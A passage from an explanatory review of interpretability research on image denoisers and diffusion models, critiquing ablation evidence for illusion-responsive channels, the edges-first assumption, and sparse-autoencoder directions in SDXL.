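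But the comparison favours the selected channels, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same pictures. When they chose channels on 34 pictures and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each picture, the median reduction was 21.8%. That would lie within the range of the random sets, but the figures are not directly comparable, because one is a median over single pictures and the other describes all 35 together. When the researchers divided the pictures into five groups instead, the median was only 8.7%. A fairer test would evaluate both the selected and the random sets on pictures not used in the selection.

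The random sets also match the selected set only in number of channels. If the selected channels are more active than average, removing them does more damage regardless of what they respond to. Drawing random sets with similar total activity would control for this.

### Illusion, position or architecture

The random sets show that the selected channels matter for the difference between the patches, but not that the illusion causes the difference. A network may respond differently to two patches just because they are in different places, and zero padding makes this possible. Ranka and Chopra tested for this by measuring the same two places in pictures of random pixels. In the attention layer, d was −0.72 for these pictures and 0.38 for the illusions on the same measure. The signs are opposite, so position alone does not explain the result for the illusions. But position has a large effect,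 and a channel could be selected because of where the patches are.

They also compared each illusion with a version that lacked the misleading surroundings. The difference between the patches was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the illusion, which supports their interpretation. However, with only 35 pictures, the uncertainty range for this comparison just included zero. A better method would be to select channels by how much their response changes when the surroundings are removed. Averaging each picture with its mirror image would also cancel any preference for left or right.

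Training may not be the only cause, since one of three networks with random weights also passed the threshold in the attention layer. The difference between the patches peaked in the middle block of the church network, but in decoder blocks of similar networks trained on bedrooms and faces. These results therefore don't support a general claim that the middle block represents illusions.

Ranka and Chopra report that the illusion signal affects the inside of the network but fades before the output. When they copied the network's activity on an illusion into its processing of the plain version, the brightness of the patches in the output did not measurably change. But a deliberate change in brightness, copied in the same way as a check, also had no measurable effect, so this version of the test cannot show whether the illusion signal does not affect the output or the copying method fails to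 deliver any signal.

Their other evidence is the total change in the output picture after an ablation. In the attention layer, removing the selected channels changed the output 9% to 14% less than removing random ones, at the two low noise levels they focus on. In the convolutional stage just before it, removing the selected channels changed the output 18% to 21% more than removing random ones. Each comparison used only five random sets of channels.

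The sets of removed channels must be equal in size for a fair comparison. In the convolutional stage, removing the 56 channels with a positive d changed the output 22% to 36% less than removing random sets did, but the random sets appear to have had 140 channels. If the squared error grows in proportion to the number of channels removed, removing 56 random channels should cause about 60% less change than removing 140. By that estimate, the 56 channels with a positive d influence the output more than average, though the paper takes the smaller change as a sign that they have little influence.

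### Whether edges come first

In the encoder of a U-Net, the receptive fields make the usual description likely, in which early layers detect edges and later layers detect larger patterns. The maps from the yeast-cell network seemed to fit it. The order was nearly the reverse in the 30-layer denoiser that Shukla and Nair (2026) describe in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*. When they displayed the picture at several layers, coarse structure was in place in the early layers, and fine edges emerged in deeper ones.

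The network is "contractive", which means that any two inputs come out closer together than they went in. A small disturbance of the input therefore cannot grow. Each layer takes the current picture x and mixes in some of the original noisy picture y:

(1 − α)·x + α·y

The layer then splits the result into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform, which represents an image as patterns of different sizes and positions. It leaves the coarse components unchanged, moves every fine component towards zero by a learned threshold, and sets fine components smaller than the threshold to zero. It then reassembles the image and applies a convolution.

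A simplified example without convolution shows how edges can appear late. It uses a threshold of 3 in the first layer, then thresholds of 0.5 with α = ½.

| Component | Noisy picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse structure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong edge | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fine noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coarse structure is correct from the start. The first layer removes the noise but also weakens the edge, which later layers restore from the noisy picture. The real network learns its own thresholds, which may follow a different pattern. Still, the design makes coarse structure easy to preserve because it reduces only fine components. When Shukla and Nair let the network reduce coarse components as well, its results hardly improved.

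Their evidence for the order is the picture at a few layers for a single image. It would be more convincing to measure the error in coarse and fine components separately after every layer, over many images.

The result and the usual rule also describe different things. Every layer of this network outputs a picture, so displaying a layer shows how much of the restoration is complete, whereas a response map from a classifier or a U-Net encoder shows where a channel is active. A channel can use edges to find a large object, and a later layer in the same network can use the object's outline to place a sharp edge.

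The blocks of a U-Net are expected to respond to fine detail near the input, coarse structure in the middle, and fine detail again near the output, because the skip connections return fine detail to the decoder. The middle block of Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli's U-Net fits this pattern, since its averages determine the large structures of a picture but not the details.

The task determines what the last layers must produce. A classifier can discard the exact positions of edges once it has recognised a cat, but a denoiser has to return each edge to the right pixel, so its last layers must handle fine detail again. A super-resolution network is given the coarse structure, so all of its layers can work on the detail. A block's depth is therefore a poor guide to what it responds to, and its map size, receptive field and distance from the output are more informative.

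### Learned directions in place of channels

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli could identify what many channels respond to in a network with 13 million weights. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) uses nearly the same design and describes it as intentionally small. Common image generators have hundreds of millions of weights, and their single channels may be harder to read. *Revelio* (2024) considers it not viable to find interpretable components directly in the layer activity of these larger models.

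A channel can respond to several unrelated patterns. For example, if a lattice changes two channels by (1, 1) and fur changes them by (1, −1), the first channel responds equally to both, so the images that activate it most would include both patterns. Combinations of channels, called directions, can separate the two. The sum of these channels responds only to the lattice, and their difference only to fur.

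A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions from examples of another network's activity. It describes the activity x at one position as a weighted sum of a few directions f:

x ≈ s₁·f₁ + s₂·f₂ + …

Training minimises the error of this sum while allowing only a few of the weights s to be nonzero. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, with a separate dictionary for each of several U-Net blocks. *SAeUron* (2025) trained each dictionary on one block's activity from all denoising steps.

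In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) combined the two approaches. Their dictionary covers four blocks of the image generator SDXL 1.0 and all 50 denoising steps, so researchers can follow the same direction from block to block. It has 10,240 directions for 1,280 channels and uses at most 20 of them at any position. Small adapters adjust for differences between blocks and steps.

One direction responded strongly to horses, cats and dogs, and its activity followed the animals' bodies. Its average response to the other objects tested was 10 to 100 times weaker. As denoising proceeded, activity related to an object generally shifted from the encoder block towards the middle block and a decoder block. The relative importance of the blocks can therefore change with the denoising step as well as with the network's design.

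Lei and Yao also tested whether the directions affect the picture. In each block, they suppressed the ten directions most associated with an object, which removed the object in most of their 16 examples. Sometimes another object with the same shape replaced it. But they subtracted up to about ten times each direction's contribution, within a limit on the total change. Subtracting the contribution once would already remove it, so subtracting it ten times pushes the activity strongly the other way. The experiment shows that the directions can steer the picture, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally depends on them. Suppressing random active directions equally strongly would be a useful control, as in the illusion study.

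The dictionary also left 40% of the variation in the blocks' activity unexplained on new prompts, though separate dictionaries for SDXL Turbo left 49% unexplained. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the reconstruction error used in training determines what a dictionary represents. A weak signal adds little to that error, so the dictionary may omit it even if the next block depends on it.

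The choice of directions for an object also depends on the random noise from which the pictures start. When Lei and Yao repeated the selection with different noise, on average only about seven of the ten directions stayed the same, so they combined results from several starts. People still have to name each learned direction, and they usually do this by looking at the images or regions where it is most active, so the objections to galleries of top images apply to directions as much as to channels.
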